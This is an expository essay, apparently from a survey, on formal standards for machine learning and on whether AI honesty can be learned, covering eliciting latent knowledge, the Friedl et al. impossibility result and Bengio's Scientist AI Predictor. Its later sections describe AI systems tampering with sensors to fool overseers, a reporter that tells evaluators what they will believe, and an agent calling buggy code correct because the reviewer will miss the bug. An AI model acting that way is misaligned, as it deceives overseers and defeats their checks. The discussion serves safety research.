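A learner with unlimited computing power gains nothing from the weaker standard, because it could replace each conjecture with the first equivalent program on a list. The weaker standard therefore doesn't help in the one-falsehood example with positive data. Charikar and colleagues count any correct description of the world as a success, and their proof that no learner succeeds in that example also covers behaviourally correct learning.

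Users who only ask questions would not notice the difference from identification, but inspectors would, because what they have proved about how today's program works may not hold for tomorrow's.

Case and Smith also considered learners whose final program may get a limited number of items wrong, and found that allowing each additional error makes more problems solvable. Suppose we know only that the first number in the row is the code of a program that gets at most five items wrong. If we allow five errors, a learner can succeed on every such row by conjecturing that program, but no computable learner can do so if we allow only four.

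In the one-falsehood example with positive data, allowing one exception is enough, because the learner can always conjecture W0. The user then has a complete set of answers with at most one error, but no indication of which answer, if any, is wrong.

With no limit on the number of exceptions, the standard may be very weak. Leo Harrington proved that a computable learner can succeed on every computable sequence if it may keep changing its program and each program may have any finite number of exceptions. This does not contradict Putnam's argument, because the exceptions may always include the next item. After a million items, the learner may have a program that is right about everything from the trillionth item onwards but wrong about item 1,000,001. When that item arrives, the learner can correct the program and still be wrong about item 1,000,002.

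### Shortlists and recurring conjectures

We can instead let the learner make several conjectures at once and require one of them to be exactly right, with no exceptions. Charikar and colleagues prove that k conjectures are enough if and only if we can divide the class of worlds into k smaller classes, each of which an ordinary learner can identify. The learner then runs one method for each smaller class and lists all their conjectures. Two conjectures were enough in the one-falsehood example because W0 forms one smaller class and all the other worlds form the other.

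Shortlists and exceptions help with different problems:

| What we know in advance (positive data) | One conjecture with finitely many exceptions | Two conjectures, one exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| at most one statement is false | possible | possible |
| finitely many statements are false | possible | impossible |
| all lamps in a two-way row work, or all those to the left of some point are broken | impossible | possible |

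Charikar and colleagues show that no fixed number of conjectures is enough if any finite number of statements may be false. But a learner that always conjectures "all are true" is wrong about only finitely many statements. In the row of lamps, two conjectures are enough: that all the lamps work, and that the working lamps start with the leftmost one seen so far. A single conjecture fails, even if we allow it finitely many exceptions. We can show the learner lamps from some point rightwards until it conjectures that the lamps far to the left are broken, then show it one more lamp on the left, and repeat. All the lamps work, but the learner keeps returning to a conjecture that is wrong about infinitely many of them.

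Neither standard is therefore higher than the other, and we cannot use Lin's rule to choose between them. The better standard depends on whether users would rather accept an error at an unknown place or an unresolved choice between complete answers.

An assistant can use a shortlist safely by asserting only what is true in every conjecture on it. Since one of the conjectures is eventually right, the assistant eventually stops stating falsehoods. But it says nothing about matters where the conjectures differ, such as the unseen lamps on the left of the two-way row.

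With labelled random examples, a learner could test its conjectures on new examples and keep the best one, so a shortlist would add little. But with positive data, a conjecture that counts too many statements as true never fails such a test. Charikar and colleagues show that if the truths arrive as random draws, the probability that a shortlist misses the truth can fall exponentially with the number of draws. How fast it falls depends on the world and the probabilities of the draws, both of which are unknown, so users cannot work out when it will be small enough.

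Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, mentions a still weaker standard called *partial identification*. The learner must make the right conjecture infinitely often and each wrong one only finitely often. In the one-falsehood example with positive data, the learner can track the lowest-numbered statement that has not yet appeared. Whenever this statement changes, the learner conjectures W0. Otherwise, it conjectures that this statement is false. In W3, s3 never appears, so the learner conjectures W3 at every step after it has registered the appearance of s1 and s2. In W0, every statement eventually appears, so the learner conjectures W0 infinitely often and each alternative only finitely often.

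The same approach works for every class whose worlds we can number. For each world, the learner checks how far down the list of statements the data match it, meaning that the statements true in that world have appeared and the others have not. Each time a world matches further than it has before, the learner conjectures it once. The learner keeps conjecturing the actual world because its match keeps getting longer. It conjectures any other world only finitely many times, because that world's match eventually can't extend past the first statement on which it differs from the actual world.

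Users get almost nothing from this. Suppose all the statements are true and they arrive as follows:

| Statements shown | Conjecture | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | W0 | 1 |
| s3 to s12 | W2 | 10 |
| s2 | W0 | 1 |
| s14 to s113 | W13 | 100 |
| s13 | W0 | 1 |
| s115 to s1114 | W114 | 1,000 |
| s114 | W0 | 1 |

After 1,114 steps, the learner has made the right conjecture four times and conjectured W114 a thousand times. Going by the most frequent conjecture would therefore mislead the user, and no other rule for extracting an answer from the conjectures is certain to settle on the truth in general. If one were, the learner and the rule together would identify the world, which is impossible here.

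### Truths that may stay hidden

Lin drops the raven problem's assumption that the ornithologist will eventually see a nonblack raven if one exists. A world where all ravens are black can then produce the same data as one where a white raven always stays out of sight. No learner can be right in both worlds, and even partial identification is impossible. Assistants face the same difficulty with claims that nobody will ever check.

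Lin's solution is to require convergence to the truth in almost all worlds. A set of worlds is *negligible* for a hypothesis if any finite data compatible with the hypothesis could be followed by further compatible data that rule out the whole set. For example, under the hypothesis that some raven is not black, the worlds in which no such raven is ever observed are negligible, because a white raven could still turn up after any number of black ones and rule out all these worlds. The bold rule is eventually right in every other world, so it converges almost everywhere.

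By itself, this standard also permits absurd methods. One of Lin's examples is a method that outputs "some raven is not black" as long as everything observed has been a black raven, and otherwise follows the bold rule. The extra worlds in which this method fails are ones where observers only ever see black ravens. Those worlds are negligible too, because observers can also see things that are not ravens.

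Lin therefore adds two requirements. The method must be *stable*, meaning it never abandons a true answer, and no other method may succeed in every world where it succeeds and in others too. He proves that some methods meet all three requirements, and that every such method generalises as we would expect. It never concludes that a non-black raven exists before someone has seen one, and it settles on "all ravens are black" if no non-black raven ever appears. Of the nine combinations of requirements Lin compares, this is the strongest that any method can meet for this problem.

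The argument gives a reason to prefer ordinary generalisation to its alternatives, but it does not show that the hidden cases are unlikely or harmless. Lin warns against ignoring a set of worlds just because it is negligible, since each world is negligible on its own and one of them is the actual world. An assistant that follows Lin's advice may forever assert a false claim whose counterexamples stay hidden.

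Convergence in almost all worlds is not always possible either. In the one-falsehood example with positive data, we can continue any finite stretch of data from W0 with a misleading stream. The streams on which a learner fails are therefore never negligible in Lin's sense. But we saw earlier that a learner can succeed with probability 1 if it knows a minimum chance for each true statement to appear in a draw. So whether a learner succeeds in "almost all" cases depends on whether we measure "almost all" by possible continuations or by probability.

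Bayesian learners, who start with a probability for every hypothesis and update it on the data, use the probabilistic measure. According to *Pride and Probability*, such learners expect their probabilities to approach the truth in almost all cases, which some philosophers count as a merit and others as the approach's main weakness. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this result. *Almost-sure* convergence allows failure only with probability zero but sets no deadline, while *almost-uniform* convergence sets a deadline if we accept a small probability of missing it.

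For example, suppose the labels in the one-falsehood example arrive in numerical order. A developer gives W0 a probability of 1/2, W1 a probability of 1/4, W2 a probability of 1/8 and so on. The learner conjectures W0 until it sees a "false" label. After ten labels, the probability that its conjecture is wrong is 1/2,048. A user could plan around this figure, but it comes entirely from the developer's starting probabilities. If another developer spread the same 1/2 probability of a falsehood evenly over the first million possible places, ten labels would barely reduce the chance of error.

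### Probable approximate correctness

A statistical guarantee can set a deadline for learning without assigning starting probabilities to the worlds. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained assistant must answer at most a fraction ε of future questions incorrectly. The guarantee assumes that the training questions come with correct answers and that all questions, in training and in use, are drawn independently from one fixed source. The learner need not know anything about this source.

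If the class has N worlds, a learner can choose any world that fits all the training answers, and it needs at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

training questions. A world that gives wrong answers to more than a share ε of questions has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random ones. The formula makes m large enough that, even for all N worlds together, the chance of such a world surviving is at most δ. For a million worlds, an error rate of 1 percent and a confidence of 99.9 percent, 2,073 questions are enough.

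Some infinite classes are just as manageable. One is the earlier example of drug doses, where the toxicity threshold may be any real number and no learner can guarantee that its errors will stop. If the learner calls a dose toxic only when it is at least as high as the lowest dose known to be toxic, all its errors lie between the true threshold and that lowest known dose. Once training includes a question from the 1 percent with doses just above the threshold, the error rate is at most 1 percent. The probability that 691 training questions include none from this group is below 0.1 percent.

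The same number of training questions, 691, is enough for the one-falsehood example if the assistant calls every statement true unless it has seen that statement labelled false. If more than 1 percent of questions are about the false statement, the training questions will almost certainly include it. Otherwise, the assistant's error rate is at most 1 percent even if they don't.

This second case shows what can go wrong when the source changes. Suppose lamp 3 is faulty and only one training question in 10,000 is about it. The assistant will probably never see the label, and so will wrongly say lamp 3 works. Its error rate is 0.01 percent, so it easily meets the guarantee. If the lamp is then installed in an operating theatre and half of all questions are about it, the error rate rises to 50 percent, although neither the assistant nor the facts have changed.

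The guarantee can survive a limited shift. If no question becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training, the error rate can rise at most tenfold, so a developer could keep the promise by training the assistant to a tenth of the promised error rate. In the example, one question became 5,000 times as common. The guarantee places no limit on errors for questions that could not occur in training. The assistant may also change the source, for example if its answers prompt new questions or people search for its mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics becomes much harder when later observations depend on earlier ones.

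Within these limits, users get more than they would from any form of convergence without a deadline. They know how much training is enough, and an agency could check the error rate on its own sample of questions.

### Logical induction

An assistant may also be uncertain about what follows from things it already knows. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π could reasonably give a probability of 10 percent that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. A consequence must be at least as probable as what it follows from, so if the digit is a 7, this must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a weaker standard that a computable method can meet. They describe it as a market:

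1. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n is the method's probability for the sentence on that day.
2. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences every day.
3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
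4. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that does not yet conflict with the proved sentences. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a limit.

A method is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Such prices exist because any trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents must therefore do neither at some price in between.

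The most important result concerns a fast program that writes out one provable sentence each day. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches one dollar as n grows, even if some of the proofs are extremely long.

Suppose the price repeatedly fell below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until the theorem prover proved the sentence, and then buy the next cheap share. It would gain at least ten cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any price below one dollar, so prices can be accurate long before the proofs arrive.

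*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares the program that writes out the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who often stated results without proving them, and the market to his colleague G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of these results to start trusting the rest. The prices also come to predict whether certain programs finish. If a fast program lists programs that all eventually finish, the price of "program n finishes" approaches one dollar. If none of the listed programs finishes, the price of "program n finishes within a trillion steps" approaches zero, and the same holds for any other time limit computable from n.

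Logical inductors are computable, so Putnam's argument applies to them. For each day n, we can write a sentence that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If we read a price of at least 50 cents as "true" and a lower one as "false", the reading is wrong every time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences approach 50 cents, so the inductor cannot keep making these errors confidently.

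We can use the same sentences to show that a logical inductor must do more computation than its traders. Suppose a program could calculate the relevant price for day n in time that grew no faster than a fixed power of n. A similarly fast program could then list, for each day, either that day's sentence or its negation, whichever is true. Every sentence listed would be provable, so the prices of these sentences would have to approach one dollar. But the prices of both the original sentences and their negations approach 50 cents. A logical inductor must therefore be slower than the programs whose patterns it is guaranteed to learn on time. Leshem's predictor avoided the diagonal argument in the same way.

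Users cannot tell from these results when the prices become reliable. Suppose we could calculate, for every sentence, a day on which its price would be above 90 cents if it were provable and below 10 cents if it were refutable. A program could wait for that day, check the price and answer yes or no. It would always answer, and would be right about every sentence that can be proved or refuted. Imamura's result on the price of silence rules out such a program. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate a bound on how long theorems take to get probabilities near 1.

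A logical inductor also never becomes nearly certain of some truths. In the long run, the price of an unprovable sentence stays below some limit short of one dollar. This applies even to true but unprovable generalisations about all numbers, however many individual cases the theorem prover has confirmed. The bold rule would accept such a generalisation after the first case. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both approach certainty about every true generalisation of this kind and have probabilities that are consistent in the limit.

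An assistant based on logical induction would give users probabilities whose errors eventually follow no easily computed pattern that anyone could exploit without limit. This is a demanding standard for mathematical reasoning, but a sentence assigned a probability of 99% on any given day may still be false. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and converges slowly.

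### Advice for the short run

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we replace its prices on any finite number of days with other computable prices, however absurd. Salmon's objection to limits therefore applies here too. Lin traces the worry to Carnap, who argued in 1945 that long-run standards don't help us decide what to believe now.

The usual reply is to add a requirement that connects the long run with the short run. Lin compares this to a party guest who may drink or drive but not both. If she must drive, the two rules together forbid her to drink, although neither does alone. Convergence together with stability can restrict present conjectures in the same way.

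Suppose an assistant receives labelled data in the one-falsehood example and has to say whether any statement is false. All the labels so far are "true", but the assistant answers "yes". If the labels continue to be "true", it must eventually switch to "no", or it will never be right in W0. But a "false" label could still arrive after the switch, which would mean the assistant had abandoned a true answer. A stable assistant that is certain to converge must therefore never answer "yes" before it sees a "false" label.

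The advice depends on the question the assistant has to answer. If it has to say which world is actual, it can conjecture W7 at the start, keep that conjecture until a label refutes it, and still be stable. A limit of one change of mind rules out this initial guess but still lets the assistant delay its first conjecture.

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, therefore requires speed as well as steadiness, so that no other method reaches the truth sooner in some world and later in none. The only method that meets both requirements conjectures W0 immediately and switches when a "false" label arrives. In other problems these aims conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally simple causal explanations of the same data. Choosing one immediately may lead to the truth sooner, while waiting avoids a possible change of mind.

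These efficiency aims answer Carnap's complaint when a convergent method exists, because they determine what the learner should conjecture today. But a user cannot learn from them how much to trust the conjecture. In the one-falsehood example, the learner should conjecture W0 whether it has seen three "true" labels or three million.

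## Checking whether honesty, as distinct from truth, can be learned

Every standard so far compares an assistant's answers with the facts. But an honest assistant states only what it believes, and training labels don't record what the assistant believes. A label can show that lamp 3 is faulty, but not whether the assistant believes it is. We therefore have to check separately whether training can make an assistant honest.

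### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, which takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of the actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. But the actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People would still see a diamond in the predicted video and approve the plan, although the predictor can forecast that video only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering.

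The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. They add a *reporter*, a part that turns the predictor's internal state into answers to questions, and train it on cases that people fully understand, where a weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that people do not understand.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and gives that answer. If a thief has left a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that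 it is safe.

An honest model and one that simulates the human labelers agree on every question that people can check, so the training scores cannot distinguish them. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

Training a reporter to match correct labels does not target honesty either. If the predictor's state represents a broken mirror as a cause of bad luck, the reporter scores best by denying that broken mirrors cause bad luck, which misreports the predictor's belief.

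Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a system knows. They rely on clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete, the system can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation tracks the fact and makes its predictions more accurate. One such case is a system that predicts a convincing video because it predicts the fake diamond.

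### When even endless data are the same

In the one-falsehood example, suppose people correctly label every even-numbered lamp, all of which work, but nobody labels an odd-numbered one. In case A, the assistant believes that every lamp works, and in case B, it believes that lamp 3 is faulty.

| Statement | Label | Honest answer in case A | Honest answer in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | none | true | true |
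| s2 | true | true | true |
| s3 | none | true | false |
| s4 | true | true | true |

The labels are identical in the two cases, so a learner that sees only labels makes the same conjectures in both. It fails in case B if it settles on a reporter that answers "true" about s3, and in case A if the reporter answers "false". A learner that chooses at random has at most an even chance of being right in at least one of the two cases.

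Weaker forms of convergence do not help, because they too depend only on what the learner conjectures on a given stream. Even partial identification fails, because the learner makes the same sequence of conjectures in both cases and so cannot settle on one reporter in case A and the other in case B. Lin's convergence in almost all worlds helped with hidden ravens because a white raven could still turn up, but no label for s3 will ever appear. A learner could give a shortlist that includes both reporters, or meet a standard that allows one exception while being wrong about s3. But the two cases differ only on s3, so the user would still not know which answer about it is honest.

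Gold's negative result has a different cause, which is that the learner only ever sees a finite part of the stream. In the one-falsehood example with positive data, s3 appears in the complete stream for W0 but never in the one for W3, so someone who saw the whole infinite stream would know which world is actual. Partial identification is still possible there because the learner fails only for lack of the complete stream. In cases A and B, someone who had seen every label would know no more than at the start.

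The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this difficulty in the raven problem by asking only about observed ravens. "All ravens are black" then counts as correct if no raven of another color is ever observed. If we likewise counted a reporter as honest whenever no human check would contradict it, the human simulator would qualify.

### Minds that no behaviour can tell apart

Psychologists met a similar obstacle earlier. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked whether they can work out how the normal mind is organised from the abilities that people lose through brain damage. He represented the mind as a network of modules that pass information from inputs to outputs. To make the psychologists' task easier, he assumed that all normal people have the same network, that damage only removes modules or connections, that an ability survives only if every path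 it uses is intact, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up in some patient. He also required success only in the limit.

Suppose a patient has four tasks: saying a word he has heard, saying a word he has read, writing a word he has heard, and writing a word he has read. If all four run through one central module, ten of the sixteen combinations of preserved and lost abilities can occur. A patient who can say heard words and write read words, but can do neither of the other two tasks, would rule this network out, because the parts he needs for those two tasks are enough for the other two.

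The psychologist can use evidence of this kind to choose between many networks. The psychologist conjectures a network that allows every combination seen so far, picking one so that no other network that does this allows only some of its combinations. This is much like the preference for smaller worlds in language generation.

The central module could instead be two modules, with the first passing everything on to the second. Damage to either one, or to the link between them, would destroy all four abilities, just as damage to a single module does. The same ten combinations would be possible, so no number of patients can show whether there is one central module or two.

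If damage can be partial, even evidence that psychologists consider especially strong may mislead them. When one patient fails only the first of two tasks and another fails only the second, psychologists usually infer that the tasks use different modules. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* recounts Glymour's counterexample, in which two modules lie on a single route and one processes ovals better, while the other processes rectangles better. Partial damage to one module in one patient and to the other module in another patient produces the same pair of opposite failures.

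The philosopher Jeffrey Bub replied that psychologists can identify the network if they assume that two networks differing only by such a split count as the same, and that damage to a module impairs, in a regular way, every task that uses it. The first assumption seems harmless, because the networks never differ in behaviour and may describe one structure in more or less detail. We cannot make the same assumption about the two reporters, because they give opposite answers about a stolen diamond, even though they agree on everything people can check.

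### A formal version of the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem mathematically. It describes the environment as a network of variables connected by cause and effect. The developers observe only some variables, and training rewards can depend only on those. The others are *latent*. In one example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured.

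An answer is honest, in their definition, if the agent considers no other answer more probable. If o stands for what the agent observes and P for the probabilities in its own model of the world, y is an honest answer to a question about the variable Y when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 60 percent, and rain and fog 20 percent each, is honest if it answers that the sun was shining. The same answer would be just as honest if sunshine had 34 percent and rain and fog 33 percent each. The definition does not require the agent to tell the user how unsure it is.

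A training strategy solves the problem if the resulting agent can answer a question about any variable, performs its original task optimally however the environment changes, and is always honest.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that if an agent observes enough to determine the answer and is sufficiently capable, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof needs some technical conditions, such as that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. They also point out that rewarding true answers encourages honesty in agents that know less. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time will make some wrong calls. But if he is rewarded for each correct call, he does best by following the linesmen, and so by saying what he believes.

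The argument fails when the evaluator, the person or mechanism that checks the answers, can be wrong. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that some code contains a bug and 90 percent sure that the human reviewer will miss it. If it answers that the code is correct, it has a 90 percent chance of a reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can predict errors the evaluator makes in training, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest, because it says what the evaluator will believe.

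The paper's main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no errors in training but would make some in other circumstances. Throughout training, the answer most likely to be true is also the one most likely to match the evaluator's opinion, so an agent that aims only to match the evaluator performs perfectly. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one instead of an honest one.

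The theorem relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once we know that the dishonest agent performs perfectly, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy may produce it. The theorem does not show that real training methods are indifferent or how often they would produce the wrong agent. Friedl and colleagues summarise it as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to succeed. That summary is too strong unless we also exclude strategies that favour one of two equally successful agents for some other reason, such as finding simple agents first.

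Such a preference does not restore the guarantee by itself, because a learner that always prefers the same reporter is right in only one of cases A and B. The preference helps only if we have reason to believe that the other case does not occur.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of these. They therefore leave out the possibility that a predictor does not use human concepts at all, which Christiano and colleagues consider a central difficulty. This makes the impossibility result stronger, because the obstacle remains even when everyone shares the same concepts. The results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the proposed Scientist AI, whose designers have their own reply to the problem.

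### More labels

Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions in a kind of game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a conceivable situation in which it produces the simulator. Even one very unlikely situation is enough to defeat the method, so a method that loses the game may still work in practice.

The most direct solution is to label more questions. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the observers, and label the result correctly because she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits the ninth. An observer who checks for only three others will notice nothing, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred, still gives correct answers. It gives wrong answers only when the AI exploits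 something that no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's circuits.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects before they label the cases. This assumes that explaining what the predictor has learned does not take much more compute than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues doubt we can rely on this. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, without waiting for an explanation, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

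Each of these methods labels some of the odd-numbered lamps. The guarantee requires labels on every lamp where the two reporters disagree, and the developers cannot check this without knowing which lamps those are.

### Preferences between reporters

Developers could instead choose between reporters by their simplicity rather than their answers, but this might favour the translator only for weak predictors and the simulator for powerful ones. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only needs to encode how the predictor represents the relevant facts. That encoding may have to grow with the predictor, while the size of the simulator depends only on people. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or physical fields, a program that counts the people in it from this description could be longer than a model of a human observer.

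Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting computing time. The translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what is happening, while the simulator has to work it out from the video as a person would. This method assumes that the training cases are hard enough to make the simulator slow, but not so hard that the translator fails too. Both might fail on an encrypted message, for example.

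A related idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its video. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft takes place, whereas the simulator seems to need the final images. But a reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before the facts are settled. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and decides only later whether to steal it. A reporter penalised for waiting can then answer "safe" as soon as the camera is rigged.

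Developers could also favour reporters that work with only a few predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor's internal state, while a simulator needs only the video and so works with many. But a simulator could include a description of its own predictor and give nonsensical answers when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model built from a few physical laws might be.

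Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but only one leaves visible traces. The simulator reports tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious. The method assumes that a dishonest reporter cannot find a story that passes all the checks, or needs a great deal of computation to find one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They leave open whether finding it would take more computation than answering honestly.

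### Looking inside the predictor

A learner could also be given the predictor's internal state, which presumably differs between cases A and B if the assistant's beliefs do. The learner would then no longer receive identical data in the two cases. But to use the difference, it has to know which states amount to a belief that lamp 3 is faulty. A state might instead represent what people would say about lamp 3.

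The informal test for knowledge suggests looking for a feature that tracks the lamp itself and explains why the predictor is accurate. Developers can disable parts of a neural network and observe the effects, much as psychologists study the effects of brain damage. Glymour's split module shows that even a complete set of such experiments may fit more than one interpretation. Someone still has to assume how internal states correspond to beliefs, and any guarantee of honesty depends on that assumption.

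In December 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that some method works in every conceivable case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues, writing more than four years later, offer no solution.

### A reporter that never wrongly answers yes

The owner of the vault may not need an answer to every question, as long as the answer "yes, the diamond is safe" is never wrong. In 2022, researchers responding to the problem asked what would follow if a method could guarantee two things:

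- safety: given correct labels for a set of easy cases, the method finds a reporter that never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no";
- generalisation: this reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either guarantee is trivial alone, since a reporter that always answers "no" is safe and one that always answers "yes" generalises. Together they seem too strong. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so we can add the new cases to the labelled set, train another predictor, perhaps on data from other sensors, and apply the method again. We can combine the reporters into one that answers "yes" whenever any of them does. The combined reporter is never wrong when it answers "yes", and each round adds cases where it correctly does so. If a suitable predictor is available in each round, nothing stops the process until the reporter is right about every case.

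The researchers found such an oracle implausible because some cases would lead people to reconsider the question itself. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it could not use any food on Earth. Its owner would hardly call it healthy, yet few people would mind owning a mirror-image diamond. The difference depends on what people value about dogs and diamonds, and labels for ordinary cases contain no information about that. The researchers looked for a proof that no method can give both guarantees, but acknowledged that they had not found one.

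Critics pointed out that the labelled set could grow forever without ever including a hard case. If the question is whether an essay is about astrology, for example, each round could add only easy essays with one more blank space at the end. One of the researchers accepted the criticism and suggested that the second guarantee might have to cover a certain share of the remaining cases.

Others objected that not every case has a true answer. Christiano and colleagues ask for honest answers only where the right answer would be clear to someone who understood what had happened. If we leave out the mirror-image dog as an unclear case, an oracle for the remaining cases is less absurd. The reporter would still need a way to tell the clear cases from the unclear ones.

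A further objection was that repetition cannot create information. Suppose two worlds fit all the labels, and the answer in some new case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no". It can answer "yes" only where that is the answer in every world that fits the labels, much as a uniform generator can safely output only what lies in the closure of its data. Adding those cases to the labelled set rules out no more worlds. Unless the new predictor brings new data or assumptions, a second round can therefore achieve only what the first could have achieved with enough computation.

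The lamp example shows how much depends on the class of worlds. If all the labelled, even-numbered lamps work, a reporter with no other information cannot safely confirm that any odd-numbered lamp works. But if one even-numbered lamp is faulty, the reporter can confirm all the odd-numbered ones, because we know that at most one lamp is faulty. A second round would add nothing in either case.

One of the researchers replied that if an argument could rule out learning honesty because two possible worlds fit the same data, it would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since labelled pictures of cats and dogs fit many other distinctions. But an ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed to be always right. If we lower the guarantee to 99 percent, we can no longer treat new answers as if they were human labels. If each round has an independent 1 percent chance of introducing an error, the chance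 of at least one error in a hundred rounds is about 63 percent.

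## Judging one proposal: the Scientist AI Predictor

In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. The basic idea, he told 80,000 Hours, is that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into definitions and theorems. It is the most developed current attempt to guarantee honesty through the way a system learns, so it is a good test for the checks.

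### How the Predictor would work

The central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and outputs a probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for what text comes next.

Before training, an automated step called contextualisation sorts the data. It records direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven mathematical statements as facts. It records almost everything else as a *communication act*, the fact that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. Whether this is true would remain an open question for the Predictor.

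The developers also choose a *prior*, which gives a starting probability to every causal model of the world and favours models with short descriptions. A causal model is a program that specifies how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. Updating the prior on the sorted data gives the *posterior*. Training minimises the loss, a measure of error that is zero only if the Predictor's answers equal the posterior probabilities.

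Another component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could explain the data. Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among them. Suppose twenty clinics report that a drug lowers blood pressure. If it does, that one fact explains all twenty reports. Training adjusts the probability of the hidden statement based on how well it helps predict the reports, so the Predictor is trained to estimate the probability of facts that nobody measured directly.

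Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the World Cup. He can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. To remove this incentive, developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and may not choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

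Finally, ordinary software around the Predictor decides what to release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is an increase of about 0.7 in log-odds.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the software withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, the Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that a toxin recipe works, but releasing this estimate has a 30 percent chance of causing harm, so the software withholds it.

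### What the accuracy results assume

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and do not depend on their consequences. This differs from truthfulness, because the posterior can be wrong. It also differs from saying what one believes, because a Predictor can meet the definition even if its answers never reveal a deduction contained in its internal state.

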